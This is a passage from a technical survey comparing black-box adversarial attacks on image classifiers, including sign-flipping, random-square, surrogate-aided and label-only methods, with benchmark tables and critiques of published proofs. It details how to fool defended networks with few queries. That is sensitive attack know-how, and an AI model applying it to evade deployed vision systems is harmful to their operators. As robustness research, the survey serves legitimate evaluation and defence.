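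Superpixel Attack beat both SignHunter and Accelerated SignHunter at budgets of 100 and 1,000 queries. On 16 of the 18 defended networks, its success rate after 100 queries was higher than SignHunter's after 1,000. Accelerated SignHunter did worse than the original SignHunter on all 19 networks at both budgets.

On the undefended ResNet-50, by contrast, SignHunter did best after 100 queries, with 50.1% compared with 47.5% for Superpixel Attack. After 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack led with 87.3%, but SignHunter was still well ahead of the parsimonious attack.

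Averaged over the 19 networks, Superpixel Attack beat the best older attack by 1.65 percentage points after 100 queries and 2.10 after 1,000. These figures understate the improvement because many of the images were misclassified before any attack, including 44.4% for Wong's network. Of the images that network classified correctly, Superpixel Attack broke about 28% within 1,000 queries, compared with 22% for the parsimonious attack and about 15% for SignHunter.

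There is still a lot of room for improvement. According to the RobustBench list, Wong's network classifies only 26.2% of all images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that mostly use gradients. AutoAttack therefore made the network misclassify more than half of the images it had originally classified correctly.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

Superpixel Attack doesn't use cross-entropy. It maximises the strongest wrong class's lead over the true class:

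$$L(x, y) = \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x) - p_y(x)$$

A loss that compares the true class with the strongest wrong class, often called the margin loss, can lead to different flips than cross-entropy. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.50, the strongest wrong class has 0.40, and all the others together have 0.10. One flip moves 0.06 from the true class to the strongest wrong class, and the attack succeeds because the wrong class now leads by 0.46 to 0.44. Another flip moves 0.08 from the true class to the remaining classes, and the true class still leads by 0.42 to 0.40. Cross-entropy favours the second flip because it depends only on the true class's probability, which that flip lowers more.

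Meunier and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the margin loss on Inception v3, using an epsilon of 0.05 and a tile setting of 50. Switching to the margin loss reduced the mean number of queries from 630 to 491 for full CMA and from 510 to 347 for the continuous (1+1) strategy, but increased it from 485 to 510 for the vertex version. All three succeeded slightly more often with the margin loss.

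Those first two savings, 22% and 32%, are about as large as DeepSearch's savings over the parsimonious attack. The DeepSearch comparison allowed for this by running the parsimonious attack with both kinds of loss and keeping the better result. That may be one reason the parsimonious attack averaged only 660 queries on ImageNet in that comparison, while Moon and colleagues had reported an average of 1,129 at nearly the same epsilon.

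Oe and colleagues ran the older attacks with the settings from their original papers. If those settings included cross-entropy, some of Superpixel Attack's lead comes from the difference in loss. The 19-network test also changes the blocks, their order and the rate at which they shrink, so it can't separate these effects. The ResNet-18 experiment is better evidence for the effect of the blocks because it kept the search and the loss fixed and changed only the blocks' shape.

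### Searching single pixels

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use blocks. It also restricts the pixels it changes to plus or minus epsilon, on the grounds that 70.43% of the changes in 1,000 images made by AutoAttack were at one of these two extremes. For each pixel, the attack tries all eight combinations of signs for the three colours and keeps the best one if it improves the attacker's objective. It chooses the order of the pixels using a second network, to which the attacker has full access. Pixels that the attack hasn't reached keep their original values, so the final image usually isn't a vertex.

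GreedyPixel's changes are hard to see, but the attack needs many queries. With an epsilon of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, it succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, using a mean of 1,997 queries. Against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, it succeeded on only 60% of images within 20,000 queries, a limit that lets it try about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels. At the same epsilon, Superpixel Attack succeeded on about 83% of the correctly classified images against what appears to be the same network, using only 1,000 queries.

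## How do the attacks rank against random search and attacks aided by a surrogate model?

On undefended networks, Square Attack, which flips randomly placed squares, needs fewer queries than the parsimonious attack or SignHunter. Attackers with a surrogate model, their own network that does the same task as the target, can need even fewer. But on adversarially trained networks, the parsimonious attack roughly matches Square Attack, and ordinary surrogates help little.

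### Random squares

Square Attack starts near a vertex and stays near one, so it searches much the same images as the two founding attacks. At each step it picks a square at a random position, chooses plus or minus epsilon at random for each colour channel inside it, and submits the result. It keeps the change if the loss rises and otherwise returns to the previous image. The squares shrink on a schedule as the attack uses up its query budget. Unlike the founding attacks, it doesn't work through a list of blocks or store gains, so any query can improve the image without a round of measurements first. The squares can also lie anywhere, which may help when a region of similar slopes doesn't line up with a fixed grid.

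The 2020 version of the Square Attack paper compared the attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks, with an epsilon of 0.05 (0-to-1 scale) and a budget of 10,000 queries. SignHunter's average query count was 1.8 to 3 times that of Square Attack. On Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 197 queries per success and had a failure rate of 0.3%, compared with 471 queries and 1.0% for SignHunter, and 722 queries and 1.5% for the parsimonious attack.

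The parsimonious attack's figures are the same as those of Moon and colleagues, so they were probably copied from their paper. SignHunter did somewhat better than in its own paper, where it averaged 579 queries, but differences of that size between experiments are too small to explain Square Attack's lead.

### Sixteen attacks in one codebase

Zheng and colleagues reduced such differences by running 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks in one codebase, BlackboxBench. The score-based attacks include NES, Bandits, SignHunter, Square Attack and the parsimonious attack. They set epsilon to 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale and allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. They attacked five undefended and three adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, and four undefended and two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

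The ImageNet test used one image from each of the 1,000 classes. The attacks ranked in the same order on five such sets drawn at random, so the choice of images probably explains little of the disagreement between studies that use samples of this size.

Their overall ranking comes from an undefended ResNet-50. Square Attack did best among the random-search attacks, a group in which they include the parsimonious attack. SignHunter did best among the gradient estimators, which independently confirms its lead over two old baselines, NES and Bandits. The grouping is a little misleading, since SignHunter compares losses at vertices just as the parsimonious attack does.

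With epsilon at 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, the parsimonious attack fooled the same network on 27% of images and Square Attack on 31%. At 32, NES reached 79% and every other attack reached 100%. When epsilon is large, therefore, only query counts can separate the better attacks.

Zheng and colleagues used the settings from each attack's original paper where available and searched for reasonable ones otherwise, so the comparison may still favour attacks with fewer settings to tune than NES and Bandits.

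### What a surrogate model adds

MCG (Meta Conditional Generator) ranked first overall in both targeted and untargeted attacks, with PRGF (Prior-guided Random Gradient-Free) close behind. Both use surrogate models. The attacker can compute a surrogate's gradient without querying the target, and images that fool one network often fool another that does the same task.

A rough calculation shows how many queries this can save. A NES estimate from $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions has a cosine of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ with the true gradient. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's. To do as well on Inception v3, NES would need

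$$m \approx 0.1^2 \times 268{,}203 \approx 2{,}700$$

directions, or about 5,400 queries. The surrogate supplies an equally good estimate before the first query.

PRGF uses this estimate to steer its random probes. BASES, another attack in the benchmark, builds each perturbation from several surrogates and uses the target's outputs only to adjust the weight of each surrogate. With ten surrogates, it searches over ten weights instead of 268,203 pixel values. *Blackbox attacks via surrogate ensemble search*, the 2022 paper that introduced BASES, reports a success rate of over 90% in targeted attacks with an average of three queries per image. The parsimonious attack needed thousands of queries for targeted attacks on Inception v3, although the two results come from different tests.

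MCG goes further by adapting its models during the attack. For each new image, it fine-tunes a generator, a network that proposes perturbations. It also trains the surrogate on the target's earlier outputs to match the target more closely. It then combines the generator with an ordinary black-box attack, so it is partly an addition to attacks such as Square Attack. An attacker could in principle use a vertex search as the black-box attack.

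Query counts don't fairly compare surrogate-aided attacks with the founding ones, because they leave out the work of finding or training a surrogate. That work is slight for ImageNet, where many trained networks are public, but it could be considerable for a private system with its own categories. Zheng and colleagues note that studies of transfer between networks commonly train the surrogate and target on the same data, which is about the best case for an attacker. MCG's first place shows the value of a good surrogate, but it doesn't help an attacker without one choose between SignHunter and Square Attack.

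At the smallest epsilon, 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, even the good surrogate made little difference. MCG and Square Attack both had a success rate of 31%, to the nearest percentage point. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless conclude that MCG, PRGF, BASES and a fourth surrogate attack do better than the rest at every epsilon.

### Surrogates and defended networks

The advantage can disappear when the target is adversarially trained. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on defended ImageNet networks with an epsilon of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. BASES succeeded on only 1.26% of images against the most robust networks, and on 12.55% when its surrogates were also robust. The success rate of LGV, which builds its images entirely on surrogates, fell from 87.39% on an undefended target to 2.17% on one with a defence from 2020.

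The parsimonious attack did better than BASES with ordinary surrogates, if results from different papers are comparable. In the test by Oe and colleagues, at the same epsilon and within 1,000 queries, it broke about 9% of the correctly classified images on Liu's two largest networks. The sets of networks may differ, and BASES is designed to use very few queries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a poorly matched surrogate can be worse than none.

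Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why a perturbation built on an undefended network seldom works on an adversarially trained one, and vice versa. They found that undefended networks respond to patterns of many sizes but are largely insensitive to some, such as very broad and smooth ones, while adversarially trained networks respond mainly to the patterns that undefended networks miss. This sensitivity might also help vertex searches that start with large blocks, which change the image in broad patterns, but nobody seems to have tested this.

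Defences reduced MCG's success rate much less in BlackboxBench. In targeted attacks with 100,000 queries, the rate was only 10% to 15% lower against defences than on the undefended ResNet-50. The larger query budget and epsilon probably helped, as did retraining MCG's surrogate on the target's outputs.

*TransferBench* (2025) gives a less favourable assessment of attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries. It describes earlier tests of them as systematically biased because they ignored the choice of surrogates and robust targets and didn't check whether the queries were needed. If the surrogates alone would have fooled the target, a count of three queries reflects how similar the networks are more than how well the attack searches.

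### Bandits at 37%

NES and Bandits still serve as baselines. In May 2026, Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, compared Bandits with Square Attack and SimBA on five undefended ImageNet networks. SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) adds or subtracts one pattern at a time from a fixed set and keeps the change if the true class becomes less probable. They attacked 100 images per network with an epsilon of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. These are the success rates of the ordinary untargeted attacks:

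| Network | Bandits | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47% | 77% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 37% | 85% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 49% | 84% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 25% | 43% | 81% |
| ViT-B/16 | 28% | 46% | 100% |
| All five | 37% | 67% | 96% |

The comparison with Bandits is weaker than it looks because Bandits ran for 5,000 iterations and the other two attacks ran for 10,000. Tariolle and Yger count each Bandits iteration as one query, but the original algorithm makes two queries per round, so the query budgets may have been equal.

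Even a query budget half as large wouldn't explain the 37% success rate. At nearly the same epsilon, Moon and colleagues fooled Inception v3 on over 90% of images with Bandits, mostly using far fewer than 5,000 queries. Inception v3 isn't an especially easy target either, since Zheng and colleagues found it at least as resistant as newer networks to some attacks, including Bandits and the parsimonious attack. Their ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier to fool. The most likely cause of the low success rate is poor settings or a faulty implementation, as with the 95% failure rate that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reported for Bandits on CIFAR-10.

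In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) compared NES with consensus-based optimisation, in which a group of candidate images moves towards a weighted average that favours the best of them. A variant called consensus hopping is very similar to NES because it draws new candidates around that average at every step. They proved that with infinitely many samples both methods approximate a step along the gradient, and the two performed about equally well in experiments.

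Consensus-based optimisation itself beat comparable methods, including NES, in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, a harder task, it came last, behind NES.

### The loss can matter as much as the search

Square Attack normally uses the margin loss, but Tariolle and Yger deliberately gave it cross-entropy in their main test. With that loss, the probability taken from the true class can spread across hundreds of other classes, which they call class drift. To counter it, they propose running the attack normally for a few steps, then switching to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class scores highest.

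They tested the remedy on ResNet-50 with a budget of 15,000 iterations:

| Square Attack with | Success rate | Mean iterations | Median iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, then a fixed target | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Margin loss | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin loss, then a fixed target | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

Changing the loss alone raised the success rate by almost 14 percentage points. The margin-loss runs seem to cover only about 75 images instead of 100, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Fixing the target gave nearly the same gain with cross-entropy and none with the margin loss, which supports their explanation. But when the target was a random wrong class, Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 53% and SimBA's to 14%.

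The parsimonious attack and SignHunter could use the same remedy, since both can run as targeted attacks. It might not help them as much, since the margin loss saved no queries for the vertex attack of Meunier and colleagues. But if a comparison runs Square Attack with the margin loss and other attacks with cross-entropy, Square Attack may need fewer queries because of its loss rather than its random squares.

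### Networks, defences and budgets

The ranking of the attacks can depend on the network. In the test by Oe and colleagues, Square Attack did much better than the parsimonious attack on an undefended ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, but the parsimonious attack matched or beat it on 17 of the 18 defended networks. Most of those differences were under one percentage point, so the two attacks perform roughly equally on such networks.

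Networks with the same name can differ between papers. Zheng and colleagues found ResNet-50 easier to fool than the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but in Tariolle and Yger's tests, Square Attack fooled ViT-B/16 on every image and ResNet-50 on only 81%. The two groups used different losses. They may also have used different versions of ResNet-50, because public libraries offer several that share an architecture but were trained differently.

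Image size is another difference. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to widths from 32 to 400 pixels, attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. This fits the linear approximation, in which each additional pixel value gives the attacker another way to change the loss.

Defences that act while the model is answering are a particular problem for sign flipping. Random Noise Defense, one of those in BlackboxBench, adds random noise to each submitted image, which can make a harmful flip look useful. An attack that compares each new loss with its best so far may then reject good flips because noise made the earlier loss look better than it was. Zheng and colleagues found that this defence mainly raised the number of queries, while adversarial training mainly lowered the success rate. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), which alters the scores to steer attacks in the wrong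 direction, also lowered success rates markedly.

Square Attack's squares shrink on a schedule set by the total number of queries allowed, so a run with a budget of 10,000 is still using fairly large squares after 1,000 queries. Its success rate at that point may understate what it could achieve with a budget of 1,000. SignHunter and the parsimonious attack have no such schedule, so their first 1,000 queries are the same whatever the budget.

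### Do NES and Bandits still make useful baselines?

In 2019, beating these attacks was good evidence that a new attack was competitive, because they were the strongest of their kind. It is now weak evidence, because SignHunter and Square Attack have both beaten them by wide margins, and Oe and colleagues left them out of their comparison. The published results for these attacks are still useful for checking a new experiment. If Bandits does much worse on Inception v3 than it did in the 2019 papers, the rest of the comparison is suspect too.

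Square Attack with the margin loss is a harder baseline for a new vertex search to beat, provided that the two have the same budget and neither has a surrogate model. The parsimonious attack can match Square Attack on defended networks, so a convincing test would compare the new search with both attacks on defended and undefended networks.

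## Does sign flipping still work when only the predicted label is visible?

On undefended networks, sign flipping works almost as well with labels as with scores. The attacker has no loss to compare, so they measure how far the image has to move along a sign vector before its label changes, and keep the flips that shorten this distance. RayS, a 2020 attack of this kind, fooled Inception v3 on 98.9% of images with an average of 748 queries. The parsimonious attack needed about as many queries with full access to the scores.

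### Distance in place of loss

A flip near the original image usually leaves the label unchanged, so a label-only attacker can't tell whether it helped. The attacker can learn more by moving the image further. For a sign vector $s$, the boundary distance is

$$g(s) = \min \{ r > 0 : \text{the model misclassifies } x + r s \}$$

The attack looks for the sign vector with the shortest boundary distance and succeeds once that distance is at most epsilon.

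The attacker finds the distance by binary search. On the 0-to-1 scale, the search can start at $r = 1$, where clipping turns every pixel value into 0 or 1. Nothing of the original picture remains, so the model will nearly always give this image a different label. The attacker then tries $r = 0.5$, reduces $r$ if the label is still wrong or increases it if the label is right, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001.

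The search works as intended only if the label changes once along the line. If the line passes through a thin region of wrong labels and back into the true class, the search can miss the nearer boundary and overestimate the distance by reporting a farther one. It never reports a false success, because the model has returned a wrong label at the reported distance.

For a linear classifier, the boundary distance leads to the same sign vector as the directional derivative. Liu and colleagues derive

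$$g(s) = \frac{m}{\sum_i s_i h_i}$$

where $m$ is the true class's lead over the nearest wrong class, and $h_i$ is the rate at which that class catches up as pixel value $i$ rises. The shortest distance therefore belongs to the sign vector with the largest sum, as in SignHunter's search. The slopes here are those of the lead, so the objective resembles the margin loss more than cross-entropy.

### How RayS searches

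Earlier label-only attacks mostly estimated gradients. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimated the gradient's direction at the decision boundary. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searched only the directions that point to vertices instead of estimating gradients, partly because of the PGD endpoints Moon and colleagues had plotted.

RayS divides the list of pixel values into halves, quarters and so on, as SignHunter does, and flips one block at a time. After each flip, it queries the model once at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the model still gives the right label, the flip hasn't shortened the distance, and RayS rejects it. Otherwise, it runs a binary search to measure the new distance.

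Suppose an image has four mid-grey pixel values, the true class leads by 0.4, and the slopes $h$ are (−4, 1, −2, 3). Epsilon is 0.05, and each binary search stops at a precision of 0.001.

| Signs flipped | Signs tried | Label at the best distance so far | Boundary distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | − − − − | Wrong | 0.200 | 11 |
| First half | + + − − | Right | – | 1 |
| Second half | − − + + | Wrong | 0.100 | 9 |
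| First value | + − + + | Right | – | 1 |
| Second value | − + + + | Wrong | 0.067 | 8 |
| Third value | − + − + | Wrong | 0.040 | 8 |

The attack succeeds after 38 queries, and the two rejected flips took only one query each. Every pixel value in the final image has changed by 0.04, so the image is a vertex of a smaller ball inside the allowed one. RayS can therefore find some images that a search over the vertices of the full ball would miss.

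Chen and Gu prove that a version of RayS that flips single values will, with enough queries, end at a local optimum, where no single flip would shorten the distance. Like the parsimonious attack, RayS needs almost no tuning. The paper's pseudocode seems to have the two cases of the binary search reversed.

### What hiding the scores costs

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network with a budget of 10,000 queries. All epsilons are on the 0-to-1 scale. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

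| Network | Epsilon | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 0.3 | 91.2%, 162, 154 | 100%, 107, 47 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.031 | 99.7%, 1,022, 714 | 99.8%, 793, 344 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 19.9%, 750, 183 | 99.8%, 574, 296 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 23.7%, 652, 362 | 98.9%, 748, 370 |

If each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, RayS, which uses only the predicted label, averaged about 850 queries per image on Inception v3. The same calculation gives 860 for the parsimonious attack and 770 for SignHunter, which both use the model's scores. The tests used different images and software, so the comparison is rough, but hiding the scores seems to have made little difference to the number of queries needed.

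One reason is probably the quick check, which means a bad flip takes no more queries than it would with scores. The objective may also help, since two of the three attacks Meunier and colleagues tested needed fewer queries with the margin loss than with cross-entropy.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

Chen and Gu also ran RayS against five defended CIFAR-10 networks, with an epsilon of 0.031 and a limit of 40,000 queries. Two networks used well-established defences, standard adversarial training and a variant called TRADES, and the other three used newer defences with higher reported robustness. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network still classified correctly. PGD ran for 100 steps, and "PGD, margin" is the same attack with a margin-based loss.

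| Defence | No attack | PGD | PGD, margin | SignHunter | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 69.0 | 46.9 |

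PGD had overstated the accuracy of the adversarial interpolation network by 28 percentage points. A network's robustness depends on its accuracy under the strongest attack, so all three newer defences were weaker than standard adversarial training, although they had scored higher under PGD.

SignHunter and RayS both flip ever smaller parts of the same list of signs, yet SignHunter left the interpolation network with 73.6% accuracy and RayS left it with 46.9%. The main difference is that SignHunter tries to increase the loss, while RayS tries to shorten the distance to the decision boundary. Chen and Gu argue that a loss can be a poor guide to how close an image is to fooling the model, while a shorter boundary distance is always an improvement. RayS also begins with changes much larger than epsilon, which may carry it past a region where the defence has made the loss uninformative.

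RayS was weaker than the best gradient-based attack on the two established defences, where it left accuracy 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher.

### Random flips on a shrinking perturbation

Sign Flip Attack, also from 2020, does without the binary search after its first step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, start from an image of another class and move it towards the original until it is just short of regaining the true label. Each round then takes two queries:

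1. Add a little random noise to the perturbation and clip it to a slightly smaller ball. Keep the result if the label is still wrong.
2. Flip the signs of a few random entries, initially about one in 1,000. Keep the result if the label is still wrong.

The second step doesn't change the size of the perturbation, but it may move the image away from the decision boundary, which would allow the next reduction. The attack adjusts how much it shrinks the perturbation and what share of the signs it flips based on how often recent steps succeeded.

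Sign flipping still works when only the predicted label is visible. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 0.031, the attack succeeded on 95.4% of images within 2,000 queries, compared with 9.1% without the flips. Most random flips don't help, though. If 60% of the current signs match those of a good perturbation, flipping one at random corrects a sign only 40% of the time. In targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, the flip step kept the target label in 24.2% of attempts.

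Chen and colleagues chose to vary signs after comparing random points on CIFAR-10. Sampling vertices fooled the network on 43.0% of images, compared with 18.2% for sampling inside the ball. Vertices did better partly because they are larger changes. A uniformly random point inside the ball moves each pixel value by only half of epsilon on average.

On ImageNet, with an epsilon of 0.031 and a budget of 20,000 queries, Sign Flip Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 98.2% of images with a median of 1,288 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack reached 96.1% with a median of 2,883. This casts doubt on the 19.9% that Chen and Gu reported for HopSkipJumpAttack on a ResNet-50. They allowed half as many queries but a larger epsilon, and HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded here on nearly half of all images within 2,883 queries, well under their budget. Their settings or implementation probably weakened HopSkipJumpAttack. On Inception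 v3, though, HopSkipJumpAttack did badly in both papers.

The two 2020 attacks had similar success rates against the feature-scattering defence. RayS fooled the defended network on about 51% of the images the network had classified correctly, and Sign Flip Attack fooled a network with the same defence on 52.3%, compared with 23.2% for PGD. None of the papers on these label-only attacks compares RayS and Sign Flip Attack directly.

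Sign Flip Attack also works for targeted attacks, since it can start from an image of the target class. RayS would have trouble with these because a line towards a vertex may never enter the target class. With a limit of 100,000 queries and random target classes, Sign Flip Attack succeeded on 95.8% of images against Inception v3, using 36,681 queries on average. The parsimonious attack used 7,485, but it had access to the model's scores and a larger epsilon of 0.05. Djilani and colleagues say that Sign Flip Attack depends on a good starting image and that its random flips may be less efficient than a more directed search.

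### Comparing two flips at one distance

RayS measures a distance precisely each time a flip passes the quick check, even when the distance is still far above epsilon. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately and testing both new directions at the same distance. If only one fools the model, ADBA keeps that one. If neither does at the current best distance, it keeps the old direction. If both do, it tries shorter distances until the two give different results or the remaining range is tiny.

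Let $a$ be the probability that a flip's boundary lies within the tested distance. If the two boundaries are independent, the test separates the flips with probability

$$2a(1 - a)$$

This probability is largest, at one half, when $a$ is one half, so the best distance to test is the median of the likely boundary distances. An attacker who tests there needs two tests on average, or four queries. The ADBA-md variant estimates the median from a fitted curve. With the published settings, it first reduces the distance to about 73% of its current value, while plain ADBA halves it.

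In the experiments, ADBA-md averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per pair of flips. These averages don't quite confirm the theory, because they include pairs that ADBA-md rejected after two queries.

The next table compares it with RayS on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with an epsilon of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries.

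| Network | RayS | ADBA-md | Reduction in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100%, 470, 295 | 100%, 198, 115 | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8%, 1,244, 721 | 99.3%, 686, 273 | 45% |
| Inception v3 | 98.8%, 672, 339 | 99.7%, 418, 149 | 38% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.8%, 1,005, 414 | 99.8%, 652, 202 | 35% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.1%, 734, 358 | 99.7%, 458, 149 | 38% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.8%, 670, 321 | 99.8%, 343, 146 | 49% |

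The ADBA paper calculates a 2.5-fold saving in queries by comparing four queries with the ten that a binary search uses. The measured saving is smaller on every network, probably because RayS already rejects many flips after one query.

ADBA trades some certainty for speed. It records a distance at which its current direction fools the model, but the true boundary in that direction may be closer. A flip can therefore replace the current direction with a worse one. Wang and colleagues found that checking for this doubled the number of queries per comparison and brought little improvement.

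### Does flipping recover the gradient's sign?

Liu and colleagues use two theorems to argue that RayS and its successors approximate the sign of the gradient and, like SignHunter, can approach the performance of FGSM.

Theorem 1 concerns $m$ sign vectors drawn independently at random. It states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, one of them has a cosine of at least $\zeta$ with the gradient if

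$$m \ge \ln(1/\delta) \, e^{C n \zeta^2}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, a cosine of 0.1, an even chance and $C = 1$, this gives about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ samples. The paper prints the number as $1.5^{13}$, which is only 195. The bound is far above the nearly 50 million samples that the normal approximation gave.

The proof is incomplete because it needs a lower bound on the probability of a high cosine, and Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound. The theorem is false for some gradients. If only one pixel value has a nonzero slope, every sign vector has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$ with the gradient. On CIFAR-10 the magnitude of that cosine is 0.018, so no number of samples would reach 0.1. The theorem needs the further condition that the slopes are spread over many pixel values, as they seem to be in real networks.

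Even if the theorem were repaired, we could conclude little from it about RayS, which changes one direction step by step and uses each result to guide the next step. If the classifier is linear, and RayS has a direction that crosses the boundary and measures distances exactly, a single pass of 3,072 flips would find every sign for a CIFAR-10 image.

Theorem 2 does deal with the halving search. It bounds the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones:

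$$\sum_i \text{sign}(g_i) \, s_i \ge \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\max_i |g_i|} \, (1 - \varpi)$$

At each level, the search may choose a block whose total steepness is less than the best block's. The term $\varpi$ is the sum of these shortfalls divided by the total steepness of the whole image. If there are no shortfalls and the slopes follow a bell curve, the bound guarantees about 59% correct signs on a 224-pixel ImageNet image. That could be enough to fool a network, since Ilyas and colleagues did so on more than 60% of images with about 60% of the signs correct.

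The theorem links the halving search to its mistakes but assumes, without proof, that the mistakes are small. A 224-pixel image has 18 levels, so the bound guarantees nothing if the average shortfall reaches a little under 6% of the total steepness. The proof also uses a block's total steepness to measure the effect of flipping it, which ignores the cancellation that slows SignHunter.

The measurements are more persuasive than the proofs. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine between RayS's direction and the gradient's sign rose as the attack used more queries. But an attack may not need to get close to that sign vector, because many very different ones can evidently fool a network on the same image. Chen and colleagues generated 100 targeted PGD perturbations for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. For 87.8% of the images, no two perturbations agreed on more than about 55% of their signs.

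### A starting direction based on frequencies

Liu and colleagues' DPAttack replaces the uniform starting pattern of RayS and ADBA with one derived from the image, without using any queries. It divides the image into small squares, often 8 by 8 pixels, and uses the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does, to describe each square as a mixture of broad and fine patterns. It then measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from square to square, draws random noise with the same variation, converts the noise back into pixel values and keeps only their signs.

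The evidence is mixed for the idea that networks are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary images. For a ViT-B/32, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 in the brightness channel and about 0.9 in the two colour channels. For a ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, to which the networks were much more sensitive.

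On ResNet-50, the boundary was still much closer along the new starting direction, at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start and 0.518 for RayS's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a positive expected agreement with the gradient's sign, which their Theorem 3 derives from an assumed correlation between the noise and the gradient. But the method draws the noise symmetrically around zero without knowing the gradient, so each pattern is as likely as its exact opposite and the expected agreement is zero.

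The explanation for Meunier and colleagues' random tiles fits better. A pattern in which neighbouring pixels share a sign has a large effect in one direction or the other, and with hundreds of wrong classes, either direction may make one of them the predicted label.

The full attack improves on this start with a dynamic version that tries several square sizes at the same distance and keeps the best. This takes about 15 queries on undefended networks and 25 on defended ones. The attack then compares the result with a second pattern, made of randomly coloured squares, and this comparison helps slightly on adversarially trained networks.

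### Blocks that keep the pattern intact

DPAttack treats each run of neighbouring entries with the same starting sign as a unit, because halving the list of pixel values, as RayS does, would cut through the starting pattern. It flips large groups of runs first, then smaller ones, comparing two at a time as ADBA does. On a 224×224 image, grouping the values into runs reduces about 150,000 values to roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs for squares of side 4, 8 or 16.

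Liu and colleagues tested the start and the blocks separately with a budget of 500 queries. These are the success rates:

| Starting direction | Blocks | ViT-B/32 | Defended WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plus | Halves | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| All plus | Runs | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| New pattern | Halves | 77.0% | 37.0% |
| New pattern | Runs | 85.5% | 50.5% |

The new start hardly helps the halving search and hurts it on the defended network. A block that contains both signs can't exploit neighbouring slopes that agree, which is also the problem with a random start in SignHunter. An all-plus start has only one run, so the method becomes ordinary halving.

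The paper also claims to prove that runs give at least as much agreement with the gradient as halves after any number of queries. The proof assumes that flipping two neighbouring runs must have opposite effects because their starting signs differ. But if both runs have the wrong signs, flipping them together helps more than flipping either one alone. The proof also assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks. The paper's measurements show instead that the steepest 2% of slopes change sign about every pixel in convolutional networks and every two pixels in vision transformers. The ablation is therefore better evidence for the runs than the theorem is.

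### Results at different budgets

The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of RayS, ADBA and the dynamic version of DPAttack, in that order, on 200 images per network. Epsilon is 0.05 throughout, which is larger than usual for CIFAR-10.

| Network | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16.5 / 22.5 / 55.0 | 25.0 / 49.5 / 66.0 | 70.5 / 87.5 / 92.0 | 89.5 / 93.5 / 97.5 |
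| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 10.5 / 17.0 / 30.0 | 22.0 / 35.5 / 48.0 | 56.5 / 75.5 / 84.5 | 71.0 / 85.5 / 92.5 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 14.0 / 18.0 / 49.5 | 22.0 / 42.5 / 63.5 | 68.5 / 89.0 / 92.0 | 86.5 / 96.5 / 98.5 |
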